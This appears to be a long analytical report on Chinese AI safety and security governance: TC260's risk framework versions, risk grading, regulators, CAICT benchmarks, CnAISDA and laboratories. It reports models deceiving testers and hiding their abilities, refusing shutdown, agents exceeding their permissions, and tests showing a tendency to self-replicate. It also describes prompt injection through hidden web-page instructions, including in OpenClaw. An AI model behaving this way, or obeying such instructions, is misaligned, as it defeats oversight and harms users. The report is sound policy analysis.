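| **Data:** poisoning | Tampering with training data, or with material a finished model consults | Security |
| **Data:** improper handling | Unlawful collection, and leaks of information held in the model | Both |
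| **Data:** false personal information | Inaccurate or incomplete output about individuals | Safety |
| **Data:** flawed synthetic data | Models that degrade; reconstruction of the original data | Both |
| **Computing:** infrastructure | Unreliable chips, stolen parameters, hijacked training runs | Both, mostly security |
| **Computing:** components | Bugs, back doors and bad settings in software, plug-ins and interfaces | Both |
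| **Computing:** supply chain | Foreign governments cutting off chips, software, tools and services | Neither |

TC260 lists injection attacks and unexpected behaviour together under model risks because the weakness lies in the model in both cases. Both tests, the direction of harm and the need for a human adversary, separate the two. In an injection attack, an outsider deceives the model. A model that behaves unexpectedly may instead deceive the people testing it, and this needs no human adversary.

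This arrangement makes some practical sense. The company that trains a model has to deal with both problems, and a model that an attacker has hijacked can look much like one that has malfunctioned on its own. But the heading gives a company little idea of how to test for them. Deceiving testers is also unlike most safety faults. Engineers can estimate how often a model hallucinates by running it many times, but a model that conceals its abilities from testers distorts the measurement. Testers need to treat such a model with the suspicion that security engineers apply to attackers, even though this risk is marked "safety" in the table.

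The item on unreliable safeguards shows how one risk can involve both AI safety and AI security. SAC/TC260 attributes part of the problem to poor training that fails to teach a model its safety rules properly. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of open-weight models, so people can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. SAC/TC260 also criticizes closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them.

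The supply-chain item is the strangest of the 17. SAC/TC260 describes certain countries that exploit technological monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain. It lists the resulting shortages as an inherent risk, though it is hard to see why a decision made in Washington is inherent in Chinese technology. An export ban is deliberate and comes from outside, so someone applying the two tests literally might classify it as a security risk. But the ban targets an industry, and no AI system malfunctions or is broken into.

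OhmyNews calls this the most notable clause in the document and argues that China, unlike the United States, sees AI risk as technology escaping the order of the state and society, with American export controls among the causes. That is a fair reading of the whole list, but TC260 already had the same item in the same class in 2024, so the clause is not a new response to recent disputes. TC260 has since added "services" to the chips, software and tools at risk.

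The remedy in version 1.0 suggests why the framework includes an embargo among the risks. SAC/TC260 told developers to consider the security of their supply chain and to track and repair flaws in hardware and software, which is ordinary advice against faulty components. TC260 seems to have treated chips that might contain back doors and chips that might never arrive as one problem of dependence on suppliers, although repairing flaws doesn't help developers who can't get chips.

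### Application risks

The application class starts with agents and then turns to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines with bodies.

| Application risk | What it covers | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents:** identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, excessive permissions | Both |
| **Agents:** reasoning and planning | Misunderstood instructions, wrong turns, hijacked goals | Both |
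| **Agents:** use of tools | Hijacked or poisoned tools, contaminated replies, overload | Both, mostly security |
| **Agents:** memory | Distorted, contaminated, stolen or wrongly kept memories | Both |
| **Robots:** perception | Attacks on sensors, blocked views, sudden changes of light | Both |
| **Robots:** physical action | Injury or damage from hallucination, control errors or broken parts | Safety |
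| **Robots:** dealings with people | Emotional dependence, manipulation, unclear responsibility for accidents | Safety |
| **Robots:** groups | Chain failures, unplanned group behaviour, malicious machines joining the group | Both |
| **Cybersecurity:** spread of attack skills | Complex attacks by people who only describe them in plain language | Both, as misuse |
| **Cybersecurity:** outdated defences | Fixed rules that fail against attackers who use AI | Both, as misuse |
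| **Cybersecurity:** autonomous attacks | An agent with a legitimate task attacking a system on its own initiative | Safety |

Of the 28 items in the two tables, 15 are marked "both", nine "safety", two "security" and two "neither". Dividing the framework into a safety document and a security document would therefore mean splitting most items. The agent risks are the most mixed, since all four combine possible attacks with failures that need no attacker.

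The mark on autonomous attacks shows a weakness in the intent test. No person intends the attack, so it is a safety failure for whoever runs the agent. But the owner of the attacked computers faces an opponent looking for a way in, and needs every ordinary security measure. The test assumes that an adversary is human, and SAC/TC260 avoids this problem by writing that the agent itself forms an "intent to attack".

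TC260's categories also overlap. Suppose a shopping agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to send money elsewhere. The hidden text is an injection attack on the model. It is also poisoning, because TC260 includes tampering with web sources that a finished model consults. If the agent obeys, its goal has been hijacked, which is a planning risk, and if it fetched the page through a browsing tool, the tool returned contaminated data. The attack then fits four items, two inherent risks and two application risks. This overlap is harmless in a checklist, since a company that works through every item will meet the problem several times, but it would make it harder to count incidents by type.

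Agents don't fit neatly among the application risks. TC260 defines these risks by how people use or abuse AI, but an agent that misunderstands an instruction because it plans badly has a flaw in the technology. Wen explains the separate headings by saying that agents' online actions now have effects in the physical world. That is a good reason to give agents a heading, but it doesn't explain why their design faults count as application risks.

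Other items concern what people read and believe. OhmyNews mentions illegal information that threatens ideological security; "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to manipulate a population's opinions; and "information cocoons", in which personalised services show people only what they already like. All three were application risks in version 1.0. Illegal output counts as "both", because the model may produce it unprompted or after a user coaxes it. Cognitive warfare is also "both", because it is misuse. An information cocoon would count as safety, since the harm comes from the system and usually nobody intends it.

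### Derivative risks

Many derivative risks can arise without any AI system failing. If a company replaces its translators with a model that translates well, the translators lose their jobs even though the model works and nobody has attacked it. This unemployment is a matter of neither safety nor security, unless safety is defined broadly enough to cover every harmful effect of a technology. The same is true of three risks that OhmyNews lists and that fit TC260's definition of derivative risks: a widening gap between people who have AI and people who don't, damage to cultural diversity, and pressure on carbon targets.

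Emotional dependence on a chatbot is closer to a safety risk than a security risk, because the harm comes from how the system behaves towards its user. China Daily quoted a warning about it from Version 2.0 of the framework.

Loss of human control is a safety risk by both tests. TC260 lists it among the derivative risks, alongside changes to work and culture, which makes it a consequence for humanity rather than a defect an engineer might find in a particular model. But TC260 classes the behaviour that would make people worry about a particular model, such as deceiving testers or refusing to shut down, as an inherent risk, and agents that exceed their permissions as an application risk.

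SAC/TC260 arranges its countermeasures in the same three classes, so a reader who looks only at the safeguards against derivative risks will miss those for models and agents that misbehave now. English-speaking researchers usually treat this misbehaviour as an early sign of the larger danger and study the two together.

Searching for *shikong* (loss of control) only partly solves this problem. In version 3.0, the term appears in a general principle on agents' behaviour and in the item on groups of robots, where it describes one machine going wrong. The definition of the derivative class uses a different phrase, 脱离人类控制 ("break away from human control"). SAC/TC260 also used "loss of control" in the English text of version 1.0 for systems that malfunction after improper use or an external attack. Version 2.0 added a warning about loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical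 weapons and missiles. Tsinghua CISS's glossary also uses the term in this sense.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

Version 1.0, released in September 2024, had only two classes, inherent risks and application risks, each with 13 items. The application risks fell into four groups: cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. The last item, under ethics, was loss of human control, headed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". SAC/TC260 described an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people. The first remedy it listed for ethical risks was to filter training data and check outputs, which is much better suited to preventing discrimination than to stopping an AI from seeking power.

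TC260 created the derivative class in version 2.0, a year later. Version 1.0 had already covered much of it, including discrimination, disruption of the social order and loss of control, as application risks, although Wen summarises the change as the addition of risks to employment and ethics. Version 2.0 was much more direct about jobs. Sheehan and Singer contrast version 1.0's vague remark about changing views of employment with version 2.0's plain statement that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly. TC260 also warned that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn, do research and create.

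Version 2.0 also took catastrophic risk more seriously. TC260 was concerned that terrorists could use AI systems to retrieve dangerous knowledge about weapons, and it repeated its advice to keep such material out of training data. In discussing loss of control, it added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence. An appendix required people to keep the final decision, and TC260 proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its principles. An expert commentary on CAC's website connected this principle with threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

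Sheehan and Singer also found that version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They were less impressed with its remedy, which was only to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others.

In version 3.0, TC260 gave agents and robots their own headings and expanded the class of inherent risks from 13 items to 17. Most of the new items concern data, including synthetic data and false information about individuals. TC260 also added an appendix on managing agents, and boxes describing real cases of unintended model behavior.

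A less obvious change is that version 3.0 no longer treats loss of control as only a future risk. Version 1.0 described it, in the Chinese wording, as a prospect nobody could rule out. In the preface to version 3.0, SAC/TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, through models that optimise and improve themselves, and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control. The item on unexpected model behaviour also moves from prediction to observation, citing reports about existing models in its supporting box.

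The principles changed accordingly. Version 1.0 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development, and includes a commitment to study shared norms for catastrophic AI risks. In the same passage, SAC/TC260 still calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. The principles don't explain what should happen if innovation conflicts with preventing a catastrophe.

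### Grading a system

The three classes sort kinds of risk. They do not show whether a particular chatbot or robot is dangerous enough to need strict controls. For this, TC260 has a separate grading system, which it introduced in version 2.0, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes, and kept as Appendix 1 of version 3.0. The system has three factors:

- **Application scenario:** what people use the AI for.
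- **Level of intelligence:** how capable the AI is.
- **Scale:** how widely people use it.

OhmyNews reports five grades of risk, with more detailed rules for each industry. Companies are then supposed to match their precautions to the grade.

A hospital might use an agent to read patients' records and prepare prescriptions for a doctor to approve. The scenario raises the grade because a wrong dose can kill. The level of intelligence also raises it, because the agent plans and carries out a task instead of only answering questions. If only one small hospital uses the agent, the scale lowers the grade, and the middle grade of the five might be reasonable. If a national hospital chain installs the same agent everywhere, one error could reach thousands of patients before anybody notices, and the second-highest grade would be easier to defend. A chatbot that tells visitors where to park would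 get the lowest grade.

These grades are illustrations, and another assessor could easily choose differently. Assessors might disagree about whether a doctor's approval lowers the level of intelligence or is a safeguard to consider afterwards, and about how many hospitals make a large scale. Sheehan and Singer found the system in version 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and noted that TC260 left each industry's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after releasing that version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

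According to China National Radio, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system for checking the grades in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This system will depend on the kinds of testing that Wang considers incomplete.

None of the three factors concerns attackers. The hospital agent gets the same grade whether the main worry is a bad calculation or an intruder who alters doses. That is sensible for judging damage, but two systems with the same grade may need very different precautions. If one hospital's agent runs on an isolated network and another's reads email from strangers, only the second is exposed to instructions hidden in a message. The grade would not reflect that difference unless an assessor counted it as part of the scenario.

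In a report summarised by the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT proposed a different way to set priorities, based on the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control "medium-low" priority because it considered the risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, although it recommended long-term monitoring. It rated leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium, because they are likely, though less damaging.

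CAICT ranks kinds of risk, while TC260 grades systems, so their results don't directly compete. But only CAICT's method uses likelihood, which is the factor most likely to go out of date. A low estimate for loss of control depends on what models can do at the time. TC260's level of intelligence at least rises with a system's abilities, and it doesn't require estimating the probability of an event that has never happened.

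### The same words in other schemes

The words "inherent" and "derivative" are now common in Chinese discussions of AI, but people who use them have not necessarily adopted TC260's three classes.

The six types of risk in CAICT's 2018 white paper fit the framework's inherent, application and derivative classes only roughly. Data and algorithm risks would mostly be inherent, and so would the flaws CAICT listed under cybersecurity. Information risks would fall under application, and unemployment, which CAICT put under society, would be derivative. Risks to the nation would be spread across the classes.

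In its January 2026 report, CAICT treated the subject as a practical problem for industry. It wanted companies to build a "safety core" into the "flywheel" by which AI innovation and AI use drive each other. A company can repair an inherent risk, such as a flaw in a model, but it has little control over a derivative one, such as a change in the national labour market. The distinction between the two therefore also limits what CAICT can ask of companies.

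CAICT and TC260 differ most clearly in how they classify the most advanced dangers. In the report that AI Safety in China summarised, CAICT divided "frontier risks" into "alignment resistance", in which a model resists its developers, and AI that develops self-awareness. TC260 separates these dangers, listing misbehaving models under inherent risks and escape from human control under derivative risks. CAICT's grouping is closer to how English-speaking safety researchers see the problem, though CAICT gives it a fairly low priority.

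Fang co-authored a paper (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that divides the risks of language models into inherent and application risks, the same two classes as in version 1.0. In July 2026, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that the authorities should watch both "intrinsic and derivative" risks, The Straits Times reported. That pair leaves out application risks, but a speech need not list every class, so it is probably shorthand rather than a rival scheme.

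The English names for the third class are inconsistent. In the table of contents of version 3.0, SAC/TC260 calls it "secondary" where it describes the risks and "derivative" where it describes the safeguards, although the Chinese is 衍生 (*yansheng*) both times. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo also spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks, according to PTI. "Derivative" is the better translation because "secondary" can mean less important in English, and this class includes the possible loss of human control.

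The documents also use "safety" and "security" interchangeably. In version 1.0, SAC/TC260 announced a review of "safety and security risks" but titled the chapter "Classification of AI safety risks". It listed "computing infrastructure security" among the safety risks and wrote "content safety" for what most translators call content security.

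## Regulators, standards bodies, laboratories and funders

Most of the Chinese institutions that can make companies act on AI anquan come from internet regulation, cybersecurity or industrial policy. The researchers who study how an AI system might escape human control mostly work in universities and a few state-backed laboratories, and they can only advise. The two groups have moved closer together since 2024. In March 2026, TC260 chose the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory to chair its new working group on AI. The laboratory has tested models for a tendency to copy themselves. Most of the working group's other leaders came from security bodies.

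### CAC and TC260

CAC has the most direct power over AI companies, because they must file with it before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, published in March 2026, counted more than 6,000 filings. CAC also runs enforcement campaigns, and CAICT lists two from 2025, one against the abuse of AI and one on common problems with online platforms' algorithms. CAC has since drafted rules for AI companions, which imitate a human friend or partner.

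CAC has mainly used these powers to control content. According to ChinaTalk, CAC's rules and enforcement rarely deal with weapons misuse or misaligned models, and regulators have hardly reacted when leading Chinese companies did badly on tests of such risks. Regulators' tone had changed somewhat by September 2026, when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

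The revised Cybersecurity Law adds little to CAC's powers over AI. China amended the 2017 law for the first time on 28 October 2025, adding Article 20 on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and anquan supervision. It also commits the state to promoting the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

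Article 20 is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes the general tasks of the state. AI Safety in China concludes that the article therefore creates no binding duties for developers. It also notes that the article doesn't directly address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a separate AI law that would require developers to monitor their models and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control. The proposal is unofficial, and the government has so far preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws.

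TC260 turns general aims like these into standards. Until 2026 it handled AI mostly in a special working group for emerging technologies, which also dealt with quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced a dedicated group, WG9. AI Safety in China lists the leaders:

- Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the chair.
- Zhang Zhen comes from CNCERT, the national computer emergency team.
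- Wei Kai comes from CAICT.
- Sheng Xiaobao comes from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.
- Hou Yuanwei comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways to get countries to recognise each other's test results. Four days later TC260 published its six priorities for the year: risk grading for AI applications, maturity assessments of companies' AI security, human-like interactive services, agents, guardrails for models, and data security. None is specifically about loss of control, though standards for agents and guardrails could cover parts of it.

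TC260's plans for agents fit that pattern. In a later report it proposed eight standards, six of them for the next year or two, with a basic security framework first on the list. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also included limits on how far agents may act alone and mechanisms for people to intervene, which would be useful against loss of control whether or not the committee intended them for that purpose.

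TC260's older work is closer to ordinary cybersecurity. In 2025 it finished China's first national standards on AI security. AI Safety in China notes that these standards deal more with current harms than emerging ones. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines on emergencies, covering harmful content, data incidents and cyberattacks. Companies grade an incident on four levels, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society.

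If a chatbot leaked sensitive personal data about many users, this would be a level 2, or "major", incident. The company would activate its response plan, contain the leak (by suspending the service, for instance), report to the regulator and then review what went wrong. If a model copied itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown, the company would have trouble categorising the incident. There would be no outside attacker, and there might be no data leak or harmful content. The reporting channel would still be useful, which is roughly AI Safety in China's argument for taking the guidelines seriously even though they don't mention loss of control.

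### MIIT and its institutes

MIIT approaches AI anquan as the ministry responsible for industry. It issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) with other bodies, including the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is the CAC's Communist Party name. The guidelines direct how China writes standards for AI technology and for its use in different industries.

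In July 2025, six months after TC260 published its plan for AI anquan standards, MIIT's own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, published a guide to standards for AI anquan governance in industry and information technology. CAICT says the guide sets out the structure of those standards in more detail. TC260 writes national standards, while the MIIT committee's guide covers only the sectors that the ministry oversees, so a telecoms company could easily fall under both.

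Much of the work that follows from such plans is routine. In late 2025 MIIT asked for comments on 325 proposed industry standards, and the first it named was for sharing intelligence about threats to AI security. The same notice covered a foreign-language version of the standard for industrial cobalt sulphate (GMT8 Press, *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publicly solicits opinions*, 2025). Because MIIT already standardises chemicals, it has the staff and procedures to standardise AI security, an advantage that a new field like AI safety lacks.

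CAICT is the most active of MIIT's research institutes in this area. It often works through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium of companies that MIIT guides. CAICT worked with more than 30 organisations to build AI Safety Benchmark, a test suite with over a million items and more than 20 attack methods. The original tests covered the state's red lines, data security and social ethics.

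CAICT has also measured hallucination, and found rates above 10 per cent in language models and above 30 per cent in models that also handle images or other media. To test coding models, it created more than 15,000 malicious requests from real open-source code, using nine programming languages and 13 methods of prompt attack. AI Safety in China reports that most of the coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

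In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of the benchmark that added "frontier safety", which includes deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This was a considerable change, because CAICT's published results in 2025 had covered only hallucination and coding models. But the first results of 2026 were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, though many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new version, and according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when the frontier tests would follow.

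CAICT cannot use these tests to keep a model off the market. Companies register for them, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes, and CAICT has usually published the results without naming the models. CAICT also does work that is security by any definition, running a database of AI vulnerabilities with a procedure for security companies and independent hackers to report flaws.

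Another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, started building its own benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will test generative models for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will feed the models many automatically varied inputs (a technique called fuzzing) and stress-test them, with people checking the process. The aims include reducing hallucination, data leaks and jailbreaks.

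The institute justified the project by saying that existing frameworks do not meet complex governance needs. This is odd, because another institute of the same ministry had overhauled its benchmark five months earlier. The new tests may have a different purpose, since the institute wants a standard platform to help industry comply with the rules. It plans to cover 31 risks in five categories, and ChinaTalk also gives 31 risk categories for the blocked keywords in a CAC filing. The match suggests that MIIT's institute started from the same list, though Chen does not say so.

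The six dimensions do not include loss of control. "Value alignment" could include some of what English-speaking safety researchers mean by alignment, but in China it can also mean agreement with official values. BotSmart, a Chinese compliance company, sells tests of "ideological alignment".

### The emergency team and the police

The response to OpenClaw, agent software that spread quickly in China in early 2026, shows how these bodies divide the work on a new technology. MIIT's National Vulnerability Database issued the first warning on 5 February, saying that some versions carried relatively high security risks. In mid-March CNCERT warned that malicious plug-ins, known vulnerabilities and instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. It later wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring,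 using and removing the software safely, while AIIA tested cloud platforms that offered it. Researchers from CAICT and two universities found a vulnerability, disclosed it and supplied a patch.

Almost all of this is security work, but CNCERT's warning about OpenClaw covered both security problems and a safety fault, the possibility that OpenClaw might misunderstand what its user wanted. An emergency team is used to dealing with any kind of failure, and it has little reason to ask whether an attacker was involved before it tells people to change their settings. CNCERT and the vulnerability database act on known flaws in software that people already use, so they have little to contribute before a developer releases a model.

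The Ministry of Public Security has a smaller visible role in AI security. Its Third Research Institute helps run WG9, which gives the police a say in what the standards require. The Ministry of State Security also issued advice on OpenClaw, in a manual with a joking title about raising lobsters.

### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the Chinese body that most resembles a foreign AI safety institute, at least from outside. Its founders launched it in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents.

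The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute took hold after Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the suggestion that China should have one. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders made "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" one of their goals. Several groups then competed to become the Chinese institute, and some set up websites claiming to represent it already. That September, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which was close to the eventual outcome.

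CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between them. Canada, France and India have also built their equivalent bodies as networks. CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development is a more surprising member because it has had little to do with AI safety. It is an MIIT institute that supports trade associations, including the one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help, or represent industry's interests against the people who worry about risks.

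Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both there. Four people stand out among those who helped to build it:

- Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, is the bluntest about the danger. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
- Xue Lan runs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and advises the State Council.
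- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads Tsinghua CISS and announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article.
- Zeng Yi has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction.

These are safety concerns in the English sense, and they set CnAISDA apart from several of the newer foreign institutes. France and India did not mention the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced theirs. The document that CnAISDA's founders presented in Paris called for warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also called for cooperation against disinformation and terrorists' use of AI.

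The body's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first and describes the body as a research network. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Britain, by contrast, had started its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu says the Chinese government supported the association's founding, but it is unclear which department did. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency.

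They conclude that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad and that the leadership probably backed it mostly for that reason. The evidence favours this view, since CnAISDA has no staff to test models. It would be wrong to call it a front, however, because its leading figures had voiced their worries publicly for years before it existed, and several of its members test models themselves. CnAISDA also became visible inside China fairly soon. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

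### Laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the most prominent Chinese work on dangerous behaviour by models. Its researchers built SALAD-Bench, a benchmark with questions on biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. In 2025 they tested 21 models as agents in situations where copying themselves might help them do their task or keep running. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. Other researchers there have studied how agents go wrong as they modify themselves. The laboratory also tests models for Chinese values such as harmony, which foreign safety researchers would not recognise as part of their field.

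Zeng, who worries about human extinction, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works as a safety institute for the city of Beijing. The institute appears to test Chinese models, and in 2025 it published a method for reducing the risk that further training will damage a model's safeguards. During the OpenClaw episode in the spring, it applied the same skills to security and produced a tool for security audits.

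The best count of university research comes from *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Concordia AI collected papers to which Chinese researchers had contributed substantially. It then listed every group with at least one researcher who was among the last two or three names on three or more of these papers, since the people named last usually guide the work. Eleven groups qualified, mostly in universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The number of papers rose from about six a month in mid-2023 to nearly 15 a month by spring 2024.

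The table gives examples of this research, including some from outside the 11 groups. The last column shows how each example is classified by the tests of direction and intent, and "both" again includes misuse.

| Who | Subjects | Side |
|---|---|---|
| **Peking University** (Yang Yaodong) | Aligning AI with the values of a society; correcting the answers of stronger models | Safety |
| **Tianjin University** language laboratory | Tests for power-seeking and self-awareness; whether alignment carries over between languages | Safety |
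| **Fudan University** language laboratory | Removing knowledge from models; watermarks; agents that follow social norms; safe use of tools | Both |
| **Microsoft Research Asia** | Misuse of AI in chemistry; written guidelines for models | Both |
| **Tsinghua University** statistical AI group | Doctored images that mislead chatbots; jailbreaking groups of agents | Security |
| **Peking University and WeChat AI** | Back doors in agents that shop or use tools | Security |

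Alignment was the most popular subject. Relatively few groups worked on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers. However, Concordia AI counted only studies of the largest models, and much interpretability research uses smaller ones.

The count cannot show whether China has more safety or more security researchers, because Concordia AI deliberately left out work on securing model parameters, training data and computing facilities. It did include work on attacks on a model's robustness, which is why the table has security entries and the list includes Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AI Security Lab. A survey of everything Chinese scholars publish on AI anquan would presumably be much longer and contain more cybersecurity.

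Concordia AI is part of the field it describes. It hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference and arranges unofficial talks between Chinese and foreign experts. It also runs a platform that monitors the risks of the most advanced models, and launched the second version in July 2026. Much of what English-language readers know about Chinese AI safety comes from its reports and newsletter. Its reporting has been useful and detailed, but Concordia wants safety research to grow, so it may well notice signs of growth sooner than a sceptic would.

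### Security companies and the compliance market

China's established cybersecurity companies treat AI as an extension of their business. 360 and QiAnXin, two of the largest, joined Huawei, Baidu, three universities and the research institute of the carmaker BAIC to write China Unicom's white paper on AI anquan governance, *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）*. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase sell services for checking AI systems, often by expanding their existing cybersecurity products.

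Filing with CAC creates much of the demand for compliance services. A five-person start-up must meet the same requirements as Alibaba, and small vendors on the shopping site Taobao offer to prepare the documents. ChinaTalk's reporter contacted several of them while posing as a student founder and was quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a full generative AI filing. One vendor left the model to the client but promised to finish the paperwork in 15 working days and give a full refund if CAC rejected the filing.

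Larger specialist firms do more than this. RealAI offers content filters, monitoring after release, and test attacks to find weaknesses in a client's model. Its services also cover interpretability and loss of control, and it publishes research, including some with Tsinghua on images that mislead chatbots. BotSmart uses its own model to judge the outputs of other models. The AI developer Zhipu has said it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before release, so at least one Chinese company pays another for what English speakers would call safety testing.

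The size of this market is uncertain. BotSmart puts it at more than 89 billion yuan in 2024 and forecasts 242 billion by 2028, which it calls annual growth of 22.3 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts these figures, with good reason. Reaching 242 billion by 2028 would take growth of about 28 per cent a year; at 22.3 per cent, it would take until 2029. If all 6,000 filings had cost the highest price the Taobao vendors quoted, the total would be 480 million yuan, about 0.5 per cent of BotSmart's figure for 2024. The rest would have to come from other services, and some of it probably reflects a broad definition of AI anquan.

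ChinaTalk also points out that demand for deeper testing might not grow. Many companies build on open-weight Chinese models that have already cleared review, which lowers their compliance costs. As long as regulators focus on political and social content, companies have little commercial reason to pay for tests of whether their models deceive people.

A company department with "safety" in its name may do little research on AI safety. In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside the one that runs Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The new department's head, Wang Yinglei, used to be responsible for livestreaming and platform responsibility at TikTok. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating training data. The department grew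 out of a data team from 2023. Good data can make a model safer, but preparing it is very different from studying loss of control.

### Grants and careers

People often say that AI security in China has degrees, qualifications, standards and a market, while AI safety depends on the enthusiasm of individuals. The claim about safety comes from a January 2024 article in Sixth Tone. In it, Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said that safety research had relied mainly on self-motivation and on people volunteering their time. Fu studied interpretability but estimated spending less than 30 per cent of the working week on safety, partly because funding was hard to get, especially from companies. Fu said researchers needed to know that working on safety would not hold their careers back.

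This is one researcher's experience from nearly three years ago in Hong Kong, where universities have their own sources of money, and Fu did not compare safety with security. But Concordia AI's findings at the time supported the complaint about funding. It had found no major state investment in safety research, either in grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, or in government plans and pilot projects. The one exception was a planned grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI, announced in December 2023. Sixth Tone did not report how much money was involved and said it was too early to tell whether the government's approach had changed.

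Prominent scientists were asking for much more, though their proposals did not commit any ministry to act. Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers work on safety, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua suggested that a tenth of capital go to it. Yao and Xue signed an international appeal for a third of all AI research and development funding to be spent on safety.

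Local governments spend money in this area mainly on companies that have registered with CAC. According to ChinaTalk, many cities and districts make registration a condition for cash rewards, refunds of research costs or cheaper computing power, sometimes worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of yuan. The money often goes only to first-time registrants, and local authorities may cap it or award it by competition. This funding supports the AI industry and rewards compliance with content rules, but companies get no comparable payment for showing that their models will accept a shutdown command.

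The security half of the claim is mostly right about standards and the market, but less so about degrees, because there is a gap in university teaching that Wu and colleagues want to fill. Someone who wants to defend language models against attackers can start from cybersecurity, an established profession with its own qualifications, but may not find a university course on defending these models.

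Conditions for safety research have improved since Fu spoke. The number of papers more than doubled within a year, apparently without a large grant programme. There are now paid jobs at the Beijing institute, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and in firms such as RealAI, and Concordia AI was hiring seven more people in spring 2026. Zhou's appointment to WG9 also shows that someone associated with safety research can gain influence over national standards. But Zhou already directed a major laboratory, so the appointment is a poor guide to a doctoral student's prospects.

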